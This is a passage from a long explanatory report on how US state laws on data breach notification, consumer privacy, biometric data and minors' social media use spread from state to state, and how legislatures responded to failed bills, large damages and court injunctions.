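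Romanosky and colleagues found no statistical link between a state's rate of identity theft and either the year its law took effect or the time its bill took to pass, which ranged from under a month to almost two years. The lack of a link makes it less likely that each state was responding separately to its own crime problem, although all of them were responding to the same news.

### How other states changed the template

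Most of the early laws followed California's closely. In a July 2005 memo, NAMIC, a trade association for insurers, counted 19 states that had enacted one. Most had kept California's definition of personal information and some form of its trigger for sending notices. But four had widened the definition, and NAMIC urged the memo's readers to keep such changes out of new bills.

Hayes (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Data Breach Laws*, compared the wording of all 50 statutes and found that they looked much alike, with small differences that mattered more when taken together. The main changes were these:

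| Provision | California, 2002 | Later laws and amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for notice | Someone acquired the data | Many states exempt breaches that are unlikely to cause harm |
| Personal information | Name plus Social Security, licence or account number | Some states add health records, fingerprints or online logins |
| Deadline | No fixed number of days | Often 45 days; 30, 60 or 90 in some states |
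| Report to attorney general | Not required | Required in many states, often above a set number of victims |

Alabama's law contains several of these changes. It requires notice within 45 days, but only if the breach is reasonably likely to cause substantial harm (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Alabama Governor Signs Data Breach Notification Law*, 2018). Companies must also tell the attorney general if a breach affects more than 1,000 residents. South Dakota's threshold is 250, according to Haynes Boone's *New Alabama and South Carolina Data Breach Laws*.

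The harm exemption made the law easier on companies, while the other changes mostly made it stricter. States also kept amending laws they already had. *Red, blue & purple data breach laws* (2025) found that the laws grew stricter over time. By 2018, 17 states had set a specific deadline, five in their first law and twelve by amendment. California added user names and email addresses with passwords to its definition of personal information in 2013, and amended its notification rules again in October 2025.

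Data breach notification laws spread and changed without a visible failure. A legislature that borrows a law will change it to suit local companies, new technology or its own idea of a better rule. So a state that passes a narrower version of Colorado's AI Act is not necessarily reacting to the repeal. The repeal is a more likely cause if the state had been moving towards the broader version before May 2026.

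### Whether the laws reduced identity theft

Supporters expected that notices would let people freeze their credit or close accounts, and that companies would protect their data better to avoid having to send one.

Romanosky and colleagues tested the result with complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, using half-yearly figures for 50 states from 2002 to 2009 (800 observations). Their method compares the change in states that adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that did not. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) gives a simple example. From 2006 to 2007, identity theft reports per 100,000 people fell from 92.5 to 89 in Colorado, which had a new law, and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico, which had no law. Colorado's fall of 3.5 and New Mexico's rise of 4.5 together suggest that the law prevented 8 reports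 per 100,000.

The full model was

log(T) = s + t + b × L + c × X

where T is the number of reports in a state in a given half-year, and L is 1 if the state had a law in force and 0 if not. X stands for traits such as income, unemployment and other fraud complaints. The constant s absorbs lasting differences between states, and t absorbs anything that affected the whole country at once. The published estimate of b implies that a law cut identity theft by 6.1 percent on average. A late draft put the figure at 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.7 to 9.8 percent. It found no sign that stricter laws did better.

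This result took time to appear. In June 2008, HP Labs Blog's *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008) described an early draft that had found no statistically significant effect.

The published estimate also implies that the notices had a large effect. The FTC complaints cover identity theft of every kind, and according to the paper, at most 35 percent of known cases were due to corporate breaches. If the laws affected only those cases, the estimate implies a reduction of about 17 percent in them. Yet fewer than 10 percent of the people ChoicePoint notified took up its offer of free credit monitoring.

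Later researchers have disagreed. In *More Than a Suspect*, Bisogni and Asghari (2020) used data for 2005 to 2017 and found a slight reduction in identity theft. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Greenwood and Vaaler (2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in the misuse of data over the longer term. In *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, Kim, Wang and Wu (2024) found that companies had significantly fewer breaches once the laws applied to them. Breaches are hard to count because the laws reveal many that companies would have kept quiet.

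Kesari reexamined about 20 years of identity theft reports and estimated the effect of each provision separately. The method, synthetic control, compares each state that has a provision with a weighted mix of states that don't, chosen to match the state's earlier record.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify residents | −5.6% |
| Report to a state regulator | −9.6% |
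| Report to credit agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Notice covers some breaches of encrypted data | −11.5% |
| Private right of action | −3.4% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

If these estimates are right, several of the changes that later states made to California's template improved it, including the harm exemption that consumer advocates criticised. Kesari suggests that companies may have tightened their security to qualify for the exemption. But Maniff and Sullivan (2016), in *Data Breach Notification Laws*, associated harm exemptions and fixed deadlines with more identity theft. Kesari also writes that there is little evidence the basic duty to notify made a difference, despite the 5.6 percent estimate.

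Comparisons between states can also understate the effect of these laws, because a national company may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, which gives states without a law some of the benefit. ChoicePoint, for example, eventually notified people in states that had no such law.

### Learning or imitation

Most legislators could not have relied on any of this research. At least 36 states had laws in force when the 2008 draft appeared, and that draft found no effect. When the published estimate came out in 2011, all but four states had passed a law.

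The early adopters learned a limited result from ChoicePoint, which was that California's law got people notified. States did not learn from California that notification reduces identity theft, because nobody knew whether it did. *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting*, an article for practitioners, attributes the later laws to the success of California's and to other states' fear that their own citizens would go without notice.

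States also imitated one another to some extent. Chris Hoofnagle of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told Pew Charitable Trusts in 2005 that other states were "a bit jealous" and wanted to do at least as well as California. Romanosky and colleagues cite Jack Walker's 1969 account of how state policies spread, in which a law that enough states have adopted comes to seem like one every state should have. Walker's account fits the later adopters better than the early ones, but no one has measured how much each motive mattered.

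Competition between states for business probably did little to slow the spread. A company's duty to notify depended on where its customers lived, so it could not escape a state's law by moving away, and a state that passed one did not put its own companies at a particular disadvantage.

### Why Congress never replaced the state laws

Congress held at least four hearings on the subject in 2005. The main obstacle to a general federal law was preemption. Companies wanted one national rule in place of many state ones, while consumer advocates feared that a weak national rule would override stronger state protections. The privacy law professor Daniel Solove wrote on TeachPrivacy, in the dispute over one House bill, the Data Accountability and Trust Act, that data brokers were seeking a weak national rule that would do this. The bill required notice only when there was a significant risk of identity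 theft, and Solove expected the companies that had lost the data to judge that risk.

Later attempts failed too, including proposals in 2011 and 2014. The Obama administration's version would also have overridden stricter state provisions. *Proposed Personal Data Notification & Protection Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, shows this state by state. Congress did pass narrower rules for fields such as health care and critical infrastructure.

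Because Congress passed no general breach notification law, states without one still had reason to pass their own, and the others could keep revising theirs. Requirements to report breaches to attorneys general and to meet fixed deadlines spread this way. A federal law that copied California's 2002 text and barred anything stricter would probably have stopped the spread of both. Each stricter state law also gave advocates more to lose if a federal law overrode state laws, which may have made a federal compromise harder to reach.

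## Privacy laws: a failed bill in Washington and a costly law in Illinois

Breach notification laws apply only when data is lost. In 2018 states began to pass broader privacy laws, which govern how companies collect, use and sell personal data. In several legislatures the hardest question was whether to include a private right of action, which lets individuals sue. Washington never passed its bill, largely because legislators could not agree on that question. Illinois had already allowed private suits in a 2008 law on fingerprints and face scans, and companies later faced claims for billions of dollars under it.

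### Washington's repeated attempts

Reuven Carlyle, a Democratic state senator from Seattle, introduced the Washington Privacy Act in 2019. Its model was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, not the privacy law that California had passed the year before, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington State Fails to Enact Privacy Act* (2019). Democrats controlled the whole state government, and many people expected the bill to pass. But House members proposed stricter amendments, including extra requirements for facial recognition, and the House missed the deadline for a vote.

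By 2020 the two chambers could not agree on whether to allow private suits. *Washington Privacy Act Fails* (2020), a post on the law blog Byte Back, explained that the Senate's version left enforcement to the attorney general alone, while the House's version let individuals sue. The session ended without a deal, and Carlyle said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Washington State Lawmakers Fail to Reach Privacy Deal* (2020) that "the impasse remains a question of enforcement."

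In 2021 the Senate passed a third version by 48 votes to 1. *The Washington Privacy Act goes 0 for 3* (Halpert and Kersul, 2021) reports that the House speaker, Laurie Jinkins, would not allow a floor vote on any bill without a private right of action. A committee chair, Drew Hansen, offered a compromise under which individuals could sue for a court order to stop a violation and recover their lawyers' fees, but could not win damages. Most business groups objected even to that, the ACLU and consumer groups held out for something stronger, and the bill died. Halpert and Kersul, who wrote from the business side, thought the Senate's version might well have passed the House if the speaker had allowed a vote.

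The next year, the Washington State Legislature (2022) considered a House bill that would have created a state privacy commission and let individuals sue for their actual losses, but it failed as well. In August 2026 the state's attorney general called for stronger privacy protections in a report. According to WilmerHale's *Washington Attorney General Publishes First Data Privacy Report* (2026), the attorney general took no position on private suits, and Washington still had no general privacy law.

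### Virginia and the states that followed

Virginia's legislators introduced a bill on January 20, 2021, and both houses had passed it by February 5, according to Inside Privacy's *Virginia Legislature Passes Comprehensive Privacy Law, the Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act*. By then Washington had failed twice to pass a privacy law and was on its third attempt.

Dave Marsden, a lead sponsor of Virginia's data protection bill, said its text came from "a little bit of California, a lot from the state of Washington", according to Government Technology's *Virginia Data Protection Proposal Will Land on Governor's Desk*. He thought Virginia had made Washington's bill simpler and shorter, and expected that other states might use Virginia's version.

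The framework divides companies into controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. Controllers must publish a privacy notice, limit what they collect, keep it secure and get consent before using sensitive data, such as health information. They also need a contract with each processor. Residents can see, correct, delete and copy their data, and can opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising, and of automated profiling that leads to significant decisions about them. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company a set time, called a cure period, to fix the problem.

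Later states kept this structure but changed the details. The figures below for the three 2026 laws come from Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026).

| | Virginia, 2021 | Oklahoma, 2026 | Alabama, 2026 | Vermont, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main size threshold (residents whose data a company handles) | 100,000 | 100,000 | More than 25,000 | 35,000 |
| Written risk assessments | Required | Required | Not required | Required |
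| Cure period | 30 days | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days, until mid-2029 |
| Private suits under the act | None | None | None | None |

By the end of 2025, 19 states had a comprehensive privacy law. *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (Francis, 2025) found that all but California's used the Washington framework. Those 18 laws covered about 108 million people, and California's covered 39 million. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont passed laws of the same type in 2026, bringing the total to 23. Jones (2026) gave the same figure in November on behalf of a technology trade association, in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*. Some law firms count 24 because they include Florida, where most of the law applies only to certain companies with over $1 billion in revenue.

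No state passed a new comprehensive privacy law in 2025, and Francis wrote that December that the "legislative tide may be ebbing". But four states passed one within the next seven months. As with breach laws, a drop in new laws did not mean that legislators had lost interest.

### Why other states could use a failed bill

Washington's failed bill was more informative to outsiders than most. The state's senators had revised the text over several sessions, and their near-unanimous votes showed that both parties could support it. The House had blocked it mainly over enforcement, so a legislator in another state who was content with enforcement by the attorney general could use the Senate's text without resolving that dispute.

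Industry support also helped the Washington framework spread, and Francis points to coordinated lobbying for it in other states. Companies had a reason to prefer it to California's law, which kept changing. That law began as a ballot initiative, which its backers withdrew when the legislature hurriedly passed a similar bill. Voters amended the law in 2020, and regulators have added rules since. Francis suggests that this instability made it harder to copy.

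Washington's failure is less clearly the reason other states left out private suits. Carlyle's Senate bill had never included them, so a state that borrowed his text left them out by default. Marsden credited Washington with the wording, but in his published remarks he did not give its deadlock as a reason for relying on the attorney general. Virginia's legislators may have preferred that arrangement anyway. The deadlock probably affected which model other states could copy. If Washington's House had won in 2020, the first law of this type would have allowed private suits, and legislators elsewhere who didn't want them would have had to remove the clause, which is a more visible step than not adding it.

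Later laws are better evidence that legislators were actively avoiding the clause. Colorado and Connecticut made the framework stricter. Virginia had defined a "sale" of data as an exchange for money, whereas Colorado also counted exchanges for anything else of value. Colorado and Connecticut both required companies to honour browser signals that opt a user out automatically, and both added protections for teenagers. Legislators were willing to rewrite much of the text to help consumers, but none of the states that adopted the framework as a general privacy law added a general right to sue.

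Consumer advocates regard this as the spread of a weak law. *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), cites a scorecard that EPIC produced with another advocacy group. Eight of the 19 states then on the scorecard received an F, and none received an A.

### How Illinois's damages grew

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires companies to tell people in writing and get their consent before collecting biometric data such as fingerprints or face scans. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. A person whose actual losses were higher can claim those instead. The legislature passed the law in 2008, and for years it attracted little attention.

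Two rulings by the Illinois Supreme Court made the law much more expensive for companies. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued after an amusement park took her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass. The court held that people could sue over the violation itself, without showing further harm. This matters for biometric data because a person whose employer stores their fingerprint without permission has often lost nothing a court could measure.

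*Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) concerned a manager at a hamburger chain who scanned her finger to get into the company's computers and see her pay slips. The court ruled four to three that the company committed a new violation every time it scanned her finger without proper consent.

Suppose a company has 100 employees who scan a finger at the start and end of each shift, 250 days a year. Each employee makes 500 scans a year, so the company commits 50,000 violations if each scan counts as a violation and 100 if each employee counts as one.

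| What counts as a violation | Violations in one year | Damages at $1,000 | Damages at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each scan | 50,000 | $50 million | $250 million |
| Each person | 100 | $100,000 | $500,000 |

The gap grows every year, and people have five years to sue under BIPA. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to up to 9,500 current and former workers, or about $1.8 million each. The majority said that judges could award less than the full amount, and suggested that the legislature review the problem.

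### The 2024 amendment

Illinois amended the law in 2024 so that a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method commits only one violation. The change took effect on August 2, 2024, according to Wernick's *Current Month (April 2026)* (2026). Plaintiffs' lawyers filed a surge of cases between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature, as Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026) reported.

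The legislature had not specified whether the new rule applied to cases already in court, and three federal trial judges decided that it did not. On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously reversed them in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad*. Under Illinois law, a change to the remedy for a violation can apply to pending cases, but a change to people's legal duties applies only to the future. The court treated the amendment as a change of remedy because the legislature had rewritten the section on damages and left the section on companies' duties alone, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

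At the February hearing, a judge had remarked that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change" (Bott, 2026, *7th Circ. Takes Up BIPA Amendment's Retroactivity*). For the company in the example, the label would cut a pending claim from $50 million to $100,000. The matter may not be closed, because a federal court's interpretation of state law does not bind Illinois courts.

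Illinois had more experience with private lawsuits over privacy than any other state. Its legislators stopped damages from multiplying but kept individuals' right to sue without proving further harm.

### Was Illinois's law a failure?

The companies that had to pay saw BIPA as a failure, while supporters of private suits saw it as a law that people were enforcing. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a BIPA case about software that recognised faces in users' photos.

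Texas passed its own biometric law in 2009 and let only the attorney general enforce it. The state brought its first case under the law in 2022, when it sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over the same kind of software. The $1.4 billion settlement in 2024 was the largest privacy-related penalty any state had obtained, according to IAPP's *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report* (2024). Public enforcement can therefore produce larger sums than private suits, but Texans waited thirteen years for a case, and Facebook had already settled in Illinois by then.

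Neither settlement is good evidence of how the law affected privacy. Supporters would need to show that companies in Illinois ask for consent more often or store fewer fingerprints than companies elsewhere, while critics would need to show that the suits drove useful products out of the state. The size of the payments cannot establish either claim. Many employers in BIPA cases had installed ordinary time clocks, and a fine of $500,000 per worker per year seems disproportionate to that.

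### Did other states learn from Illinois?

Other states regulated biometrics differently. Most of their general privacy laws treat biometric data as sensitive, require consent, and leave enforcement to the attorney general. Legislators may have seen what happened in Illinois and avoided it, but the difference in the laws is not enough to show that.

The dates fit that account poorly. Texas ruled out private suits in 2009, before anyone had won much money under BIPA. Washington did the same in a separate biometric law in 2017, two years before *Rosenbach*. Its Senate passed the first Washington Privacy Act in March 2019, weeks after that ruling, but the bill's drafters had already chosen to rely on the attorney general for enforcement. Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Connecticut had all passed general privacy laws that did not allow private suits before *Cothron* was decided in 2023.

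Opponents of private suits also had arguments that did not depend on Illinois. In Washington, a critic of the House's 2021 version called it "a huge gift to the trial lawyers", according to IAPP's *House fails to pass WPA, bill sponsor says it remains alive*. Businesses make the same complaint about many kinds of consumer law. The Illinois law most likely gave businesses a vivid example and strengthened the opposition to private suits that they and many legislators already held.

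### Vermont's veto

Vermont is the best test of whether a state could add private suits to the general framework. In 2024 its legislature passed H.121, which would have let individuals sue in limited circumstances. Governor Phil Scott vetoed it on June 13, and the legislature failed to override him. His main objection was to the private suits, according to Biometric Update's *Vermont governor rejects privacy law that would be among strongest in US*.

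His other objections make the test harder to interpret. Miller (2024) reported that he opposed the bill's code on children's data and its "expansive definitions", which he said would put small and mid-sized Vermont businesses at a competitive disadvantage. He asked legislators to adopt Connecticut's law instead, and noted that New Hampshire had largely done so. He argued mostly from competition and consistency with neighbouring states, not from evidence that private suits had worked badly.

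Legislators kept working on privacy, passing a children's code as a separate law in 2025, and on June 16, 2026, Scott signed a general privacy law that closely follows Connecticut's. Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) calls it one of the broadest in the country. The law applies to fairly small companies, lets people question some automated decisions about them, and covers unusual categories of data, such as brain activity. Only the attorney general can enforce it.

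Vermont clearly reshaped its own failed bill, and legislators gave up more than private suits. The 2024 bill would have banned the sale of sensitive data, but the 2026 law allows it with consent. The earlier bill also set a stricter limit on how much data companies could collect, whereas the new law ties the limit largely to the purposes that a company discloses. EPIC and Consumer Reports urged legislators to vote against the 2026 bill, according to EPIC's *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026).

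The legislature added a statement that it will consider allowing private suits if the attorney general does not get enough money to enforce the law.

### Where private suits survived

Some states have continued to allow private suits in privacy laws, mostly on narrower subjects. Washington's legislature, which had deadlocked over private suits for data in general, allowed them for health data in the My Health My Data Act of 2023. The act protects health information that federal medical privacy rules do not cover. A violation counts as a violation of the state's consumer protection law, which already let people sue.

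Washington did not copy Illinois's remedy, however. Under the consumer protection law, people must show that the violation injured them, and they recover their actual losses and lawyers' fees. A company that scanned a worker's finger 500 times would therefore not automatically owe 500 fixed payments. A judge can triple the damages, up to $25,000, according to Recording Law's *Washington Data Privacy Laws* (2026).

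Vermont made a similar exception in 2026, when it left private suits out of its general privacy law but allowed them in a law on genetic tests sold directly to consumers. Until mid-2028, customers must notify the company and give it 30 days to fix the problem before they can sue.

Massachusetts could become a much bigger exception, because its bill covers personal data in general. The state House voted 146 to 0 in June 2026 for a version that lets individuals sue the largest holders of data and leaves enforcement against smaller companies to the attorney general. Representative Tricia Farley-Bouvier, who co-chairs the committee on technology, said the aim was to protect local businesses and put "more teeth" into enforcement against big technology companies, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). The Senate passed its own version 40 to 0 in September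 2025, and the two chambers still have to agree on a final text. In *Lawmakers should finish what they started*, the ACLU of Massachusetts asks supporters to press for a right for individuals to sue in that text and warns that technology companies are lobbying to weaken it.

If Massachusetts keeps the clause, its law will be the first based on the general framework to let individuals sue over ordinary privacy violations. If negotiators remove the clause to reach a deal, that would be stronger evidence of avoidance than Virginia's law, because legislators would have voted for private suits and then given them up.

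Legislators' caution about private suits spread much further than any reluctance to regulate privacy. After California, 22 states passed general privacy laws despite the failed bill in Washington and the very large claims in Illinois, and all 22 left enforcement to public officials. In Congress, the SECURE Data Act, a House Republican bill, follows the more modest state laws. It has strong preemption and no private right of action (Rice and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026*). Many state AI bills also leave out private suits, although their sponsors may have borrowed that choice from privacy law without having Washington or Illinois in mind.

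## Social media laws for minors: copied after courts blocked them

Most states avoided the provision in privacy law that had caused trouble elsewhere, but legislatures kept passing laws on children's use of social media after federal judges began blocking them in 2023. Some of the new laws had nearly the same rules as the blocked ones. By June 2026 states had passed more than two dozen laws on children and online services, according to *Children's Online Privacy in 2026*, a survey by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

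The usual challenger is NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta, Snap and X. It argues that the laws violate the First Amendment rights of users, including minors, and of the companies that choose which posts to display.

### Utah's two attempts

The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes Utah as the first state to strictly limit minors' use of social media. Utah's Social Media Regulation Act of 2023 would have barred companies from giving anyone under 18 an account without a parent's permission and from showing ads to minors, according to MediaPost's *Utah Asks Court To Reinstate Social Media Restrictions*. The Act was due to take effect on March 1, 2024.

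NetChoice sued on December 18, 2023. It challenged both the Act's definition of a "social media company" and its restrictions, according to the timeline in Tech Policy Press' *NetChoice v. Reyes*. A group of Utah residents sued separately. One of them had escaped a polygamous family at fifteen and used social media to hear from others trying to leave.

Utah never defended its 2023 Act in a hearing. Legislators moved the Act's start date to October 1, and the state's lawyers asked the judge to cancel a February hearing because the legislature was "likely to repeal and replace the law", Byte Back reported. Governor Spencer Cox signed two replacement bills on March 13, 2024. By then judges had blocked similar laws in Arkansas and Ohio.

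The main replacement, the Minor Protection in Social Media Act, let minors open accounts without a parent's permission. It dropped the ban on ads but limited the data that companies could collect from minors and sell. Companies had to:

- identify users under 18 with at least 95 percent accuracy
- set minors' accounts to maximum privacy, so that only connected accounts could see or message them, and get a parent's consent before loosening those settings
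- turn off autoplay, endless scrolling and push notifications for minors
- offer supervision tools that the minor could choose to switch on, with a supervisor who need not be a parent.

The other bill, HB 464, let minors and their parents sue for $10,000 if excessive use of an algorithm-driven service damaged the minor's mental health. A company could strengthen its defense by limiting minors to three hours a day and blocking their access from 10:30 p.m. to 6:30 a.m.

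State officials believed the 2024 Act would hold up in court, according to Fortune (2024). But the residents who had sued called the new statutes "equally (and in some respects, more) problematic" in their amended complaint, *H.Z. v. Hass* (2024).

Judge Robert Shelby of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah issued a preliminary injunction against the main Act on September 10, 2024, three weeks before its start date. His opinion in *NetChoice v. Reyes* (2024) depended mostly on how the Act defined the companies it covered, which were those whose sites let users "interact socially". Shelby concluded that this definition singled out social speech from speech on other subjects, such as news, sport or shopping, and rejected Utah's argument that it described a site's structure. A law that treats speech differently because of its subject faces strict scrutiny, so the government must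 prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

Utah could not prove either. Its evidence on mental health was a 2023 advisory from the US Surgeon General, which described benefits as well as risks, and a statement by the psychologist Jean Twenge. Most of the studies Twenge cited showed only a correlation between social media use and poor mental health. Shelby also found no evidence that making a teenager press "play" or "next" would reduce the time they spent online.

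He thought the Act covered both too little and too much. A teenager could get a notification about a favourite team from ESPN but not from X, and could autoplay videos on Disney+ but not on YouTube. Minors could still spend as long as they liked on social media. Yet the Act also covered Dreamwidth, a publishing and social networking site that does not promote itself to minors or use endless scrolling or push notifications. He also thought Utah had not shown that existing parental controls were inadequate. Only about half of parents used them, but the state's evidence suggested that the others did not know about them, did not know how to use them or did not want to.

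The rewrite therefore changed the duties but not whom they applied to, even though NetChoice had raised that problem in its first complaint. Legislators replaced the 2023 Act before a judge ruled on it, so they were guessing which parts a court would reject.

The Tenth Circuit heard Utah's appeal in November 2025. The argument centred on whether the law targeted the content of speech, according to Welsch's *Utah urges court to reinstate social media law for minors*. The next month a judge in Louisiana struck down that state's law, and Utah told the appeals court that Louisiana's definition differed from its own (Utah Attorney General's Office, *Appellants' response to Appellee's Rule 28(j) letter*, 2025). The Tenth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

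### Arkansas loses three times

Arkansas also passed its first social media law for minors, Act 689, in 2023. The Act required certain companies to verify the age of anyone in the state who wanted an account and to check that minors had a parent's permission. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas in *NetChoice v. Griffin* (2023), the state conceded that social media carries a great deal of protected speech but called the Act's burden slight and its aim important. The court issued a preliminary injunction against the Act that year.

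The court made the injunction permanent in 2025, ruling that the Act was vague and not narrowly tailored to protecting minors from objectionable content (Bloomberg Law, *Arkansas Social Media Verification Law Struck Down by Judge*, 2025). Arkansas appealed to the Eighth Circuit, where the case was still pending in June 2026.

Legislators did not wait for the appeal. They passed two more laws in 2025:

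- Act 901 barred platforms from using designs, algorithms or features that they knew could harm users in certain ways, and let parents sue over harms such as eating disorders. The same court blocked it on December 15, 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reported.
- Act 900 amended the Social Media Safety Act of 2023 and would have required platforms to regulate minors' access. Judge Timothy Brooks blocked it on April 20, 2026, because it likely violated the First Amendment (Axios, *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law*, 2026).

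*Court Enjoins Another Arkansas Segregate-and-Suppress Law* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the Act 900 opinion: "Arkansas cannot sentence speech on the internet to death by a thousand cuts." The attorney general's office said it would "continue to vigorously defend" the Act, the local news site White River Now reported.

Arkansas shows how little a court defeat can deter legislators, even when they have lost in their own state and know the judge's reasons. Act 901 shifted the focus from age checks to harmful features, much as Utah's replacement law had. But legislators in both states kept writing restrictions that covered a large amount of lawful speech, which was the judges' main complaint.

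### Laws and rulings in other states

The table gives the latest position found for each law. Where no later date appears, the position is that of June 2026.

| State | Main rule | First rulings | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Parent's consent for under-16s | Judge blocked it in early 2024 and permanently in April 2025 | Sixth Circuit reversed, June 18, 2026; NetChoice was preparing a Supreme Court petition in October |
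| Mississippi | Age checks; parent's consent for under-18s | Judge blocked it in July 2024 and again in June 2025 | In force; the Fifth Circuit suspended the injunction in July 2025 and the Supreme Court declined to intervene |
| Tennessee | Age checks; parent's consent for under-18s | Judge refused to block it, June 2025 | Sixth Circuit sided with NetChoice, late August 2026 |
| Florida | No accounts under 14; parent's consent at 14 and 15 | Judge blocked it, June 2025 | In force; the Eleventh Circuit halted the injunction |
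| Georgia | Age checks; parent's consent for under-16s | Judge blocked it, June 2025 | Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge, October 15, 2026 |
| Louisiana | Age checks and parental consent | Judge struck it down, December 15, 2025 | Still blocked |
| Virginia | One hour a day for under-16s | Judge blocked it, February 27, 2026 | State has appealed |
| Nebraska | Age checks; parent's consent for minors | Judge blocked both, late June 2026 | Rule on a dashboard for parents stands |
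| California (design code) | Age estimation, data limits, ban on manipulative design | Judge blocked it | Ninth Circuit freed the age and data rules, March 12, 2026, but not the design ban |
| Colorado | Warnings to young users | Judge blocked it, November 6, 2025 | Attorney general dropped his appeal, December 2, 2026 |

Mississippi, Tennessee, Georgia and Florida passed their laws in 2024, after the first Arkansas injunction, and Nebraska and Virginia followed in 2025. Most of these states chose parental consent, the same basic design that judges had blocked in Arkansas and Ohio. This persistence is clearer than in any of the privacy cases.

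However, a list of passed laws cannot show whether the rulings discouraged other legislatures. Some may have dropped consent bills they would have passed if courts had not blocked the laws in Arkansas or Ohio.

### How the designs moved

Legislators also tried designs that relied less on parents' permission to open an account. These overlapped with the consent laws and did not replace them.

**Limits on addictive feeds** restrict how a platform selects and delivers posts. California requires a parent's consent before a minor can receive an "addictive feed", and that rule has taken effect after a mixed ruling from the Ninth Circuit. New York's law has a similar rule and also bars notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's consent. The law cannot take effect until about six months after the state finishes the regulations it proposed in September 2025.

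Supporters argue that such rules regulate a product's design, not its content. Utah won part of that argument in July 2024, when Shelby rejected NetChoice's claim that Section 230, the federal law protecting platforms from liability for users' posts, barred the state's limits on autoplay and notifications. *Utah Federal District Court Beats Back NetChoice's Typically Overbroad Section 230 Arguments* (2024), by the privacy group EPIC, described content-neutral design rules as constitutional and "increasingly frequent". But in September, Shelby blocked the Act on First Amendment grounds.

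**Warning label** laws require platforms to display a message but don't restrict minors' access. Colorado's law required platforms to discourage underage users, and Minnesota's requires a mental health warning at login. NetChoice argues that Minnesota is turning companies into "mouthpieces" for the state, according to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*. It made the same argument when it sued New York on November 13, 2026 over state-written warnings (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026). Label laws compel companies to speak instead of restricting users' speech, which raises a separate First Amendment problem.

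**Design codes** set general duties for services that children are likely to use. California's is the best known, and Maryland, Nebraska, South Carolina and Vermont have also passed them. NetChoice sued over South Carolina's code four days after it took effect in February 2026, but by June no judge had blocked it.

Some of these laws require companies to take reasonable care to protect minors. Colorado has had such a rule since October 2025, and kept it when it repealed the duty of care in its AI Act. Colorado's legislators evidently found a general duty acceptable in a law about children.

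**App store age checks** shift responsibility for checking users' ages from each platform to the app store. The store must find out a user's age category and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys anything in one. Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed such laws in 2025, and Alabama became the fourth state in February 2026. A judge blocked the Texas law before its January 2026 start date, but the Supreme Court let the state enforce it while the lawsuits continue, in an unsigned order that gave no reasons (NPR, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*, 2026). Louisiana delayed its law to July 2027, and Alabama's starts in January 2027.

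After another technology trade group asked a judge to block Utah's app store law, the legislature removed the state's power to enforce it and left enforcement to private lawsuits. Both sides then agreed to end the case, according to Loeb & Loeb. A group that wants to stop a law before it takes effect normally sues the officials who would enforce it, and the amendment left no such officials. States had left private lawsuits out of general privacy laws to win business support, but Utah used them to protect a law from business opposition. The amendment kept the law's requirements for app stores but postponed most of the law to May 2027.

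### Why legislators kept going

Concern about children is the most obvious reason states copied these laws after courts blocked them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle states' claims over teenagers' social media addiction, according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado will get nearly $615M as Meta reaches $17B settlement with states* (2026). Twenty-nine states, including both California and Kentucky, began the case in 2023. When Colorado asked the Tenth Circuit to revive its warning law, Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief in support. Few subjects unite so many state governments, and voters can picture a harmed child more easily than a biased hiring program. The same concern now drives state laws on AI chatbots for minors.

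This explains why legislators keep introducing these bills better than it explains what the bills contain. A Nebraska legislator worried about children could have chosen a narrower design than the consent rule that courts had already blocked in Arkansas and Ohio.

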